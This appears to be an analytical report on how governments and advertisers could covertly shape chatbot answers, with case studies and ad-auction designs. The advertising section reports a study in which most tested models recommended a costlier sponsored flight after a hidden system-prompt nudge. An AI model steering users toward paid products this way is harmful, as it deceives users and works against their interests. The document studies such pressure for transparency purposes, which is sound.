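# Detecting covert political and commercial pressure on chatbot behavior

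## What covert pressure is, and what search engines and social media showed

Covert pressure on a chatbot is an attempt by an outside party, hidden from users, to change what the chatbot tells them. The outside party may be a government, an advertiser, an advocacy group or another company. Search engines and social media platforms faced the same problem earlier. Businesses paid for higher places in search results that looked impartial, and officials privately asked platforms to take down posts. Chatbots now have enough users to be worth pressuring. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. In a February 2026 poll, 39 percent of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections.

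### Four questions

Many things can change a chatbot's answers. To decide whether covert pressure caused a particular change, an investigator has to find out who made a request, what that party could offer or threaten, what the company changed, and who learned of it.

How hard a request is to refuse depends on what the asker can offer or threaten. An advertiser can bring money or take it elsewhere, and an official may control a licence or an investigation. Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change speech it carries or produces, when no law or court order requires the change. Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar, told a US Senate committee that the word has two meanings. An official may try to persuade, with an argument that gains weight from the office, or to coerce, with an open or implied threat of retaliation. In practice, it is often hard to tell whether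 a polite request carries an implied threat.

A request can be private without being wrongful. Volokh gives the example of security officials who ask a news outlet to hold a story because it would get intelligence sources killed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jawboning* likewise describes some forms of the practice as a legitimate part of governing and others as illegitimate and possibly unconstitutional. A request can also count as pressure even if it fails. If a company listens to an official and changes nothing, no test of its chatbot would reveal the request.

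Several other causes can produce the same change in answers. A statute or a published court order may restrict a chatbot far more than a phone call would, but users can read it. Public criticism is open too: a senator who calls a chatbot biased on television has told everyone. (Officials often use both channels at once, and then only the private half is covert.)

Companies also make their own editorial choices. Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, states that it aims for political even-handedness. Metaxa and Engler attribute such choices partly to company leaders' beliefs and partly to the political climate. A borderline case is a company that softens its chatbot's answers because it expects trouble from a regulator that has not yet contacted it. This is an editorial choice because no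 outside party has tried to influence the chatbot, even if the answers are exactly what the regulator would have wanted.

Bias can also be accidental. In 2023 researchers compared language models' answers with a US opinion poll and found that the models differed more from some groups than from others, including older and widowed Americans. Lobbying is an unlikely cause of those differences.

All of these can look alike from the outside, so investigators have to establish separately whether the answers changed, why they changed, and whether any government involvement was lawful. The answers may have changed without anyone asking, the company may have ignored a request it received, and a request it followed may have been legal.

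### The places where an answer can change

Chatbot users interact with a deployed model, meaning the trained model together with its instructions, filters, search tools and interface. Pressure can affect any of these parts.

The model first learns from training data, a large body of text that the company selects. Leaving out one kind of publisher or adding more of another can shift what the model tends to repeat, and Metaxa and Engler point to evidence that training data significantly influences political answers. The company then trains the model further to shape how it answers. It can use this stage, called post-training, to make the model present several viewpoints on a question where it would otherwise have taken a side.

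The remaining places lie outside the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. One added sentence can steer the model away from a topic. Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents for the model to use while it answers, so whoever decides which sites the search tool may return also influences the answer. Filters are programs, such as Llama Guard or NeMo Guardrails, that screen the model's input and output. They may alter the user's message or block it, and a block produces a refusal, which is a response that declines all or part of the request. If a chatbot carries advertising, another layer selects the sponsored material and places it in or beside the answer.

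The times below are rough. They follow from how each part works rather than from published measurements.

| Place | How fast a change takes effect | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, since the company usually has to train a new model | Almost nothing; the new model also differs from the old one in many unrelated ways |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | A version note, if the company publishes one; otherwise only different answers |
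| System prompt | Minutes to hours | The text itself, at companies that publish it |
| Retrieval | Minutes for a company's own list of blocked sites; longer for a new web page, which the search tool must first find | The sources the chatbot cites, but not the ones it passed over |
| Filters | Minutes to hours | A refusal or a stock message, but not the rule behind it |
| Advertising layer | Seconds, with a fresh choice for each question | The label, if there is one |

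Training data is slow to change and hard to aim precisely, so it would be of little use to someone who wants to change one particular answer before an election. The system prompt, filters and retrieval settings are quick and easy to change, and a company could alter them for a fortnight and then restore them. Metaxa and Engler describe the disclosure of system prompt changes as inconsistent across the industry and warn that a company may also adjust the model itself without announcing it.

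Outsiders can reach two of these places without the company's help. They can publish web pages for a chatbot to learn from or retrieve, hoping to change its answers, and the company may know as little about this as its users do.

### Search engines and paid placement

By 2001 several search engines were selling places in their results. That July the advocacy group Commercial Alert complained about seven companies, including AltaVista, Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The group argued that a paid result without a clear label was a concealed advertisement.

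In its reply of June 27, the FTC (2002) distinguished paid placement from paid inclusion. In paid placement, a website pays for a higher rank than relevance alone would give it. In paid inclusion, a website pays to enter the search engine's index, or to enter it sooner, and the payment need not affect its rank. The staff argued for labels because search engines had historically ranked by relevance, so users could reasonably assume that the top result was the most relevant, and an unlabeled payment might deceive them.

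The seven companies ran twelve search sites. Eleven of the sites already separated paid rankings from other results, but not all of them labeled the paid rankings clearly. Some used "Sponsored Links", which is clear enough, while others used "Products and Services", "Resources" or "Spotlight", or no label. The staff judged that none of the companies using paid inclusion disclosed it adequately.

In a Consumers Union survey that the FTC cited, 60 percent of US internet users had not heard or read that some search engines took fees to list certain sites more prominently. After learning this, 80 percent said disclosure was important. Yet 56 percent said a clear label would make no difference to their use of a search engine, while 30 percent said they would use it less. A company therefore stood to lose only some of its users if it disclosed the payments, and none if it hid them and nobody noticed.

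The staff recommended no formal action but said this was not a finding that the practices were legal. In a letter to the companies the same day (FTC, 2002), the staff asked them to clearly distinguish paid rankings from other results, explain paid inclusion, and avoid statements that might mislead people about how results came to be listed.

The companies complied for a while. By June 2013, however, the agency's staff had seen a "decline in compliance" and wrote again, this time to seven general search engines and 17 specialized ones. Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”* quotes the new guidance. The background shading that marked advertisements had become too faint for many people to see, and in one industry survey about half of the respondents did not recognize the ads on a results page. The staff now asked for stronger shading,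 a border or both, along with a plain text label above the ads or at their upper left. Search engines that read results aloud also had to disclose the advertising aloud. In a cover letter to the specialized search engines, Engle (2013), the FTC official in charge of advertising practices, asked them to make clear when results depended even partly on a third party's payment. The agency's announcement, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *FTC Consumer Protection Staff Updates Agency's Guidance to Search Engine Industry*, extended the principle to any future form of search.

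Both letters were requests, and Engle acknowledged to Search Engine Land that the FTC would still have to prove deception in any enforcement case. The system stayed roughly honest because outsiders could check it. A Search Engine Land journalist had written to the agency a year earlier about lapses visible on the results pages.

### Social media and requests to remove posts

On social media, the pressure that drew the most attention came from government officials, who usually wanted posts removed. In *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms*, Volokh (2024) explains why officials target platforms. To control a debate through newspapers, a government would have to approach thousands of them, and each would be defending its own words. Many are also used to quarrelling with officials. By contrast, a few platforms carry the speech of millions of other people, and they have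 less reason to fight for any one post. Volokh adds that advocacy groups and large businesses also press platforms, and that these pressures are sometimes combined, as when campaigners call for both government action and an advertiser boycott.

The best-documented episode concerns the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the summary of facts published with the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), White House officials publicly and privately called on the platforms to do more about vaccine misinformation. The Surgeon General published an advisory urging them to act. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention alerted them to misinformation trends and flagged example posts. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA spoke with them about election misinformation before the 2020 and 2022 elections.

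Some of the private messages were blunt. Volokh's Senate testimony quotes an appeals court opinion in the same case, in which officials wanted content gone "ASAP" and one described removing bad information as among the "easy, low-bar things" a platform could do to satisfy the White House. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision and cast doubt on some of the factual findings behind it, so the passages are better evidence of the messages' tone than of their effect. The justices found that the government had played a part in at least some moderation decisions, but that the platforms had their own reasons and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' Covid posts before the disputed contacts started. The case went back to the lower courts and ended in a consent decree in March 2026, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

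The companies later gave their own accounts, which are less helpful than they might seem. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, which owns Facebook, wrote to the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook for months to take down some Covid content, including humor and satire, and had shown frustration when the company disagreed. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible action and left the choices to the companies (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to 'censor' some COVID-19 content*, 2024). In September 2025 a lawyer for Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, sent the same chairman a similar letter. The lawyer wrote that Biden administration officials had pressed the company to remove posts that broke none of its rules, but that it had continued to set and enforce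 its policies independently (Brown, 2025).

Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, disputed Alphabet's letter. Twenty Alphabet employees had given interviews to the committee under criminal penalty for false statements, and by Raskin's account none described coercion or undue pressure. He noted that the letter was unsworn, and that within days of it YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Donald Trump. He suspected that the new administration had promised or threatened something to get the letter.

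Raskin is a party to the dispute, and many of the quoted answers amount to "not that I can recall". Most of the questions also concerned coercion and threats, whereas Alphabet's lawyer wrote only of officials pressing. Officials could have pressed hard while staff still felt free to refuse. But one health executive did not remember feeling any pressure, which is harder to reconcile with the letter. Raskin's suspicion remains unproven, but evidence of this kind is generally difficult to rely on because a company may describe past pressure in whatever way suits the officials who now have power over it.

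Trump administration officials made their own removal requests in October 2025. On October 2, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, at the government's demand. Apple also took down other apps, including Eyes Up, which collected videos of immigration raids. Meta then removed a Facebook group for sightings in Chicago, two days after an activist tagged Bondi in an October 12 post about it. The group had nearly 100,000 members, according to *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al.*, the case page of FIRE, the free speech organization that represents the group's creator. Meta said the group had broken its policy against coordinated harm, according to the Associated Press article *Meta bends to federal pressure, deletes ICE surveillance watchdog page* (2025), but dozens of similar groups stayed up.

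The creators of the group and of Eyes Up sued, and in 2026 a federal judge granted them a preliminary injunction. Law & Crime's *'Government-coerced enforcement'* describes the evidence behind that ruling, which was unusually good. Facebook's moderators had earlier removed only five of the group's thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments. Apple had reviewed Eyes Up in August and let it stay. Both companies reversed their decisions immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials then publicly took credit.

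### Why chatbots are harder to watch

Little of that evidence would exist if the same officials had asked a chatbot company to change an answer. The creator of the Chicago group knew that it had disappeared and roughly when, and had a reason to go to court. When a chatbot stops mentioning a group, no author receives a notice. The owner of a website that the chatbot stops using as a source might see fewer visitors, but would have to guess why.

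A chatbot also tends to give one answer, while a search engine gives a list. A reader of search results can compare entries and find a demoted page further down, but a chatbot's prose answer offers no such list, and nothing on the screen shows that a fact is missing. The remedies in the FTC's letters are suited to separate items that a company can shade, border or label. They work poorly when a payment or a phone call has changed which adjective the chatbot uses.

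The answers can also disappear or vary. Metaxa and Engler note that Google's AI-written search summaries vanish when the user closes the page, as do ChatGPT conversations held without logging in. When a history is kept, the company holds it. Two people who type the same question may get different answers because the model's output varies at random, or because their chatbots have stored different information about them. OpenAI added this kind of memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and most of its large competitors followed. The same model may also behave differently in another company's product, where different filters apply. A user therefore learns very little by comparing an odd answer with a friend's.

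Chatbots are easier to test than social media feeds in one respect. An outsider can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times, change one word, and compare the results, which is the basic method of an algorithm audit. But this tests only the chatbot's current behavior, so auditors can't tell whether an answer has changed since last month unless someone asked the question then and kept the reply.

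## Government pressure on chatbot answers

Governments have five main ways to influence what a chatbot tells people. They can write binding rules about its content, attach conditions when they buy it, threaten the company with an investigation, make a private request, or run a chatbot of their own. Private requests are the most likely to stay covert, but the other four can also have parts that users never see.

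This list adapts a broader one from the *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025) by the Global Network Initiative, a forum where technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics work on free expression and privacy. The brief sorts government interventions into binding or "hard" governance, non-binding or "soft" governance, investment, procurement and use, and "diffuse and informal" interventions, which range from energy policy to jawboning. An investigator needs finer distinctions than a survey of AI policy does, such as between a letter that an official posts online and a private phone call. Investment and non-binding guidance matter less here because they are slow and indirect ways to change a particular answer.

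### Binding content rules

China has the most explicit rule. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require generated content to reflect "core socialist values". According to the Global Network Initiative, the requirement extends to training data. Developers must also file a security self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and obtain a licence before they release a model. They are strictly liable for the content it generates, so a court can hold them responsible without proof of fault, and Chinese courts have enforced this.

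A company that refuses these terms cannot lawfully launch its chatbot in China, which gives the regulator strong leverage. The effect on chatbots' answers is still hard to establish. Most Chinese chatbots reached the general public only after the rule took effect, so researchers have no earlier, unrestricted versions to compare them with. Researchers have measured how often models refuse to criticize governments, but they cannot tell from a refusal rate which rule, official or training choice caused it.

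China's rule that chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" is public, but the way it is applied mostly isn't. The phrase is too general to show which answers are permitted, so companies have to work out what the regulator will accept, and some of that probably happens in private during licensing. A user in Shanghai can read the rule and still not know which answers it has changed.

Russia also imposes political requirements on model outputs, according to the Global Network Initiative, and Russia, Turkey and China block some AI services. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. A block can change answers indirectly by giving the government bargaining power, since a company may adjust its chatbot to get back into the country.

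### Purchasing conditions

The US federal government has used its purchasing to influence chatbot answers. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two conditions for the large language models (the models behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asked for such a judgment or can readily see it.

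The exception makes this partly a disclosure rule, because a developer may give a model a slant if users can find out about it. But the order also has a particular target. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes its ban on favoring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and DEI is the only example in that sentence. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending. His guidance to agencies that December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restated the principle but left out "such as DEI". A company that reads only the guidance sees an even-handed rule and doesn't learn which answers the president had in mind.

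Vought's guidance turns the order into contract terms. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, instructions for users, and a way for users to send feedback. For some uses they may ask for much more:

- the system prompt
- the kinds of output that the filters restrict
- the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
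- any changes made to comply with the regulations of another government

The last item could reveal some foreign pressure, but only to the purchasing agency and only if the pressure took the form of a regulation. The list has no equivalent item for changes that US federal officials requested.

Agencies must make these terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They must also give their employees a way to report answers that break the two principles. This reporting requirement probably matters most for covert pressure, because each report is in effect a government complaint about a specific answer, and it can reach a company that stands to lose a contract. Vought did not require anyone to publish these reports.

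The guidance does not bind national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there where practicable. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences and AI that contractors use incidentally for administration. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in its summary, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, that the guidance bars no particular model and mainly requires vendors to supply information. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A more basic difficulty, according to the Global Network Initiative, is that nobody has a clear way to define bias objectively or to show that a model has none.

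The policy is in force, and agencies are still writing it into contracts. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy from, also drafted a standard AI clause. Will reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). On October 1, Will reported that the GSA had issued the clause for immediate use ahead of formal rulemaking (*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the effective date as October 19 and describes the final clause as aimed at safeguarding government data. Harper reports that on October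 20 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent buyers template language for the neutrality principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

No public evidence so far shows that a company changed a consumer chatbot because of the order. A company might do so, because adjusting one model for everyone may be cheaper than maintaining a separate federal version. The government can also use its purchasing power against a single supplier, as in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, but that dispute was about how the military could use Claude rather than what Claude tells the public.

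### Investigations and demand letters

On July 9, 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a nonprofit asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the six had put Trump last and that one had refused to answer. He considered the last-place rankings contrary to the facts because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states.

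The Missouri Attorney General's Office was inconsistent about which chatbots ranked Trump last. Its letter to Microsoft includes the company's chatbot, Copilot, among the three. Its press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, instead lists ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. If only three chatbots ranked him last, one of these accounts is wrong.

The ranking is also a matter of judgment, and Bailey weighed different evidence from what ChatGPT cited. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked ChatGPT the question, the chatbot cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock", and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal (JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*).

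Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, the Merchandising Practices Act, which lets him investigate deceptive business practices. His theory was that because the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral, biased answers would mislead consumers. He also suggested that the companies might lose a federal "safe harbor" that protects online services from some lawsuits. Brown (2025) argues in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* that Bailey misdescribed this protection. It covers content that other people create, regardless of whether a company calls its own content neutral.

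In his letter, Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" and information. He wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed its algorithms to treat people differently because of their politics. He also asked for records explaining Trump's ranking and for all documents about suppressing or demoting material to produce a "deliberately curated response". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, a column by a technology journalist, points out that this last request could cover virtually every document about how a company trains its models. So the companies faced a large amount of work, and they knew which answer had caused it. Changing that answer would have been an obvious way to avoid a second letter, although Bailey never asked for a new ranking.

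It is unknown whether any company changed its chatbot's answers in response to the letters. No lawsuit followed, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, which asserts that the threat "no doubt put considerable pressure" on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers. That is a reasonable guess about OpenAI's incentives, but not evidence that OpenAI revised anything. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond to Platformer. JTA's query suggests that ChatGPT still discussed the subject in the week of the letters, but a single query cannot show whether its ranking changed later.

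Bailey deliberately made the letters public. His office announced them in the press release and posted all four. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main aim of such letters, since the documents they produce can embarrass a company into changing its policies. Bailey also chose his targets selectively. He had not written to xAI, even though Grok had just been calling itself "MechaHitler". The Global Network Initiative notes that members of Congress from both parties did write to xAI about Grok's antisemitic posts. If the four companies replied to Bailey, they did so privately, so any covert part of this case would have begun after the press release.

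India had a similar episode in February 2024. A user posted Gemini's answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a government minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google on social media of violating Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. The information technology ministry then advised AI companies to get permission before releasing insufficiently tested models, but withdrew that requirement about two weeks later. The episode is one of the few in which a company acknowledged acting on an answer after an official objected to it. But the user's post was already attracting criticism, so Google might have acted even if the minister had not objected.

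### Private requests

Among the means of influencing chatbots, government pressure best fits the definition of covert pressure and has the least evidence. In December 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report alleging that the Biden administration had tried to control AI to suppress speech. They objected to the administration's efforts to make companies prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and harmful or biased outputs, and to federal funding for tools that detect misinformation.

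Much of this was open policy. For example, the administration announced in July 2023 that leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The Global Network Initiative lists these as a case of government influence without legislation, and summarizes them as safety testing before release, cybersecurity, watermarks for AI-generated material and reports on what models can do. The companies also promised research on avoiding harmful bias, which is the part closest to the Republicans' complaint. The closest thing to a reply is the administration's description of the commitments at the time as safety measures. Both the complaint and that description could be accurate, because an official may sincerely want less biased models and a company may still understand "less biased" as an instruction about political answers.

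To show covert pressure, the committee would need private messages in which officials asked for particular answers to change. In March 2025, three months after the allegation, its chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products, Platformer reports. No private message of this kind about a chatbot appears to have become public since.

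Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review difficult content decisions, has tried to get the evidence from governments. Asare-Kyei (2026), a board member, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that in 2026 the board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It chose countries whose governments had often asked social media companies to remove posts or hand over user data, reasoning that they might be making similar requests to AI companies. Among other things, the board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to make a model produce or withhold specific information, or promote or avoid particular opinions.

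Fifteen agencies replied, and none supplied the information. Most, including every agency in Brazil and Germany and three of the four in India, told the board they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's technology department said answering would cost too much, and did not reply after the board narrowed the request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding records, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons. India's Election Commission refused on grounds of commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal.

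The refusals are weak evidence of government pressure, because an agency can claim an exemption without having anything damaging to hide, and the police routinely refuse to confirm or deny that they hold records. The Election Commission's reply is the most interesting because it cited trade secrets, which suggests that it has records to withhold. Those records could still concern something harmless, such as correcting the date of an election. The replies from agencies that reported having no records are some evidence that those agencies made no formal requests, but an official who telephones a company may leave no record for a freedom of information officer to find.

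### A government's own chatbot

The clearest documented change in a chatbot's political answers happened on a US government website. On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, where a chatbot helps people find federal information and services. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times, describes the chatbot's first two days.

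On the first day, someone asked whether there had been widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. The chatbot replied that official federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". It also contradicted him about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the chatbot's answers generally relied on government records, even when those records contradicted the administration. Democratic politicians noticed, and Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of the chatbot stating that Joe Biden had won.

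On September 30 the chatbot gave a different reply to the same question about fraud: "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." But it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, answering "No" and citing the official price index.

These replies clearly changed from a factual answer to a refusal, but the cause is unknown. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give people accurate information, and AFP could not establish whether officials had altered the settings.

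Somebody probably changed the chatbot deliberately. Random variation usually changes the wording of an answer, but the new reply reads like a stock message from a filter or the result of an instruction in the system prompt. The inference would be stronger if someone had asked the question many times on both days. Only a few replies were published, so the chatbot may sometimes have refused on the first day too.

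The motive is less certain. Officials may have wanted to stop the chatbot from embarrassing the president. The timing fits, because his opponents had just publicized its answers. Officials may also have decided that a government information service should stay out of arguments about elections, which is the literal meaning of the refusal. The inflation answer is evidence against a general order to avoid contradicting Trump, but officials could still have made a hurried fix for the one subject that had attracted attention.

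America.gov also does not fit neatly into the definition of covert pressure, because the government operates the chatbot and no outside party had to press anyone. If a private company supplied the model, officials could have given instructions as an ordinary customer. But the effect on users is similar, since an answer disappeared and the White House did not explain why. People found out because the launch had drawn attention to the chatbot and several of them had saved its earlier answers. The same change might have gone unnoticed on an ordinary day a year after the launch.

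### Which cases were public from the start

| Case | Leverage | Known change in answers | Public or covert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's content rule | Licensing and liability | No unrestricted version for comparison | Public rule, but its application is largely hidden |
| Turkey's ban on Grok | Court order blocking the service | None established | Public |
| US order on "woke AI" | Federal contracts | None established | Public, but complaints to vendors may stay private |
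| Missouri letters | Consumer protection investigation | None established | Public, but any replies were private |
| India's objection to Gemini | Accusation of breaking the law | Google said it had addressed the issue | Public |
| House allegations about the Biden administration | Alleged government pressure on companies | None established | Alleged covert pressure; much of the evidence was public policy |
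| America.gov | Direct control by the government | At least one question about the 2020 election went from an answer to a refusal | Unannounced, but visible to users |

The table contains no confirmed case of a government privately asking a chatbot company to change an answer, but this is very little evidence that such requests are rare. Laws and executive orders have to be published to take effect, and an attorney general who wants political credit will issue a press release. A private request becomes known only if somebody leaks it, sues over it or forces its disclosure, as happened with requests to social media companies, and few chatbot users would know they had a reason to sue.

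The known cases probably also overrepresent the United States, where officials publicize their demands and journalists can often obtain the documents, and officials who benefit from a public fight. Those officials tend to choose subjects that attract attention, such as how a chatbot ranks the president, while private requests may be narrower and duller.

Companies may also be more willing to comply with private requests than public ones. A company that changes an answer after a public letter risks looking weak, and journalists can check for the change by asking the chatbot again. Both risks are much smaller when the request is private. If companies do comply more often in private, the public cases understate how often they comply overall, but nobody has the data to test this.

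## Advertising and paid steering of answers

Advertisers can pay a chatbot company to show a labeled ad beside an answer, place a product inside the answer, or instruct the model to argue for the product. A labeled ad is ordinary advertising as long as the answer stays the same. The other two arrangements change what the chatbot tells people, and they become covert pressure if the company hides the payment from its users.

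### From the bid to the text on the screen

A company that sells labeled ads can keep the auction separate from the answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*. In their system, the model first writes its answer without ads. Advertisers have already submitted finished ads and bid on broad topics such as hotels or airlines. The platform estimates how well each gap in the answer matches each topic and weights the bids accordingly. If a hotel chain bids 50 cents for hotels and 10 cents for airlines, its ad is worth 42 cents (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10) in a gap with an 80 percent chance of matching hotels and a 20 percent chance of matching airlines. If there is only one gap, the ad with the highest value wins and its advertiser pays the second-highest value. The platform then inserts the ad word for word, with a label. The model never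 receives the bids, so they cannot affect the rest of the answer.

To place a product inside the answer, the platform holds the auction before the model writes. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such designs. In one, by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, advertisers compete for a single paragraph. The platform picks the winner based on relevance, bid and the chance of a click, then gives the winning ad to the model as material for that paragraph. The model might receive a prompt like the sample in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), which asks for an answer of exactly three sentences that mentions the advertiser once and connects the ad to the answer "very naturally".

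Dütting and colleagues go further and let advertisers bid for influence over each word. A language model writes by giving each possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one. In their design, each advertiser has its own model, and the auction blends the models' probabilities according to the bids. If one advertiser's model gives a brand name a 60 percent chance of coming next, another's gives it 5 percent, and the first advertiser bids three times as much, a simple weighted average gives the name a 46 percent chance. No single sentence is the ad, so the platform could only label the whole answer. These designs are research proposals, not running services.

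A company that wants the model to argue for a product can use a much simpler setup. It marks the paid products in a catalog and adds an instruction to the system prompt, and the bid only decides which products are marked. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues gave 23 models a soft nudge toward a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. The paper re-examined that result and found that a short request for a table was a partial defense, which defeated the steering in twelve models. But few people would think to ask for a table unless they already suspected steering.

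Companies that want ads in the middle of their chatbots' answers, where the ads are part of the advice, also have a reason to leave off the label. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed people pairs of answers that differed only in where the same ad appeared. When the ad carried a "Sponsored" label, readers' preferences shifted toward placing it at the end. Readers may therefore accept ads in the middle more easily without a label.

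### ChatGPT's ads since February 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, which Fortune (2026) lists at $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages. AdExchanger reported a launch price of $60 per thousand views, with Target, Ford and Adobe among the first advertisers. OpenAI had extended the ads to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11. In mid-November, the marketing blog post *Paid vs Earned in AI Answers* (Satish M, 2026) put the total at 89 countries.

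Advertisers write "context hints", plain descriptions of the conversations where they want their ads to appear. OpenAI says it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads, and shows the most relevant ad first. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* instead lists the current question, rough location and device, but not what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats. OpenAI may apply different rules in different countries.

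OpenAI's central promise is answer independence, meaning that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also promises to label every ad and keep it visually separate from the answer.

Outsiders can check by looking whether ads are labeled and separated from answers, and two groups have done so. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that SE Ranking, a search marketing company, ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 25.94 percent of them. Every ad appeared below the answer and contained a single offer. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers and also found the ads "clearly separated" from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is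 seeing them*.

The researchers' main finding was that accounts simulated in richer neighborhoods were less likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income in the neighborhood was associated with 2 percent lower odds of getting an ad, which compounds to about 18 percent lower odds for $10,000. The researchers could not tell why.

OpenAI's promise about ads near sensitive topics is hard to check. In February the company said that ads would not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. SE Ranking later found them on 28.69 percent of healthcare prompts and 28.76 percent of prompts about news and politics. But SE Ranking had chosen commercial questions, and at least one in the news category was about a newspaper subscription, so these figures may not show that OpenAI broke its promise. The rules also changed four times between March and August, by the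 count in Southern (2026), *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. An auditor would need dated copies of the rules to know which version applied to a given ad.

Nobody can tell by looking at the screen whether an answer is independent of advertising. SE Ranking found that answers above an ad named the advertiser's brand 4.44 percent of the time and cited the advertiser as a source 3.63 percent. Search Engine Land concluded that buying an ad does not appear to make a brand significantly more likely to feature in the answer.

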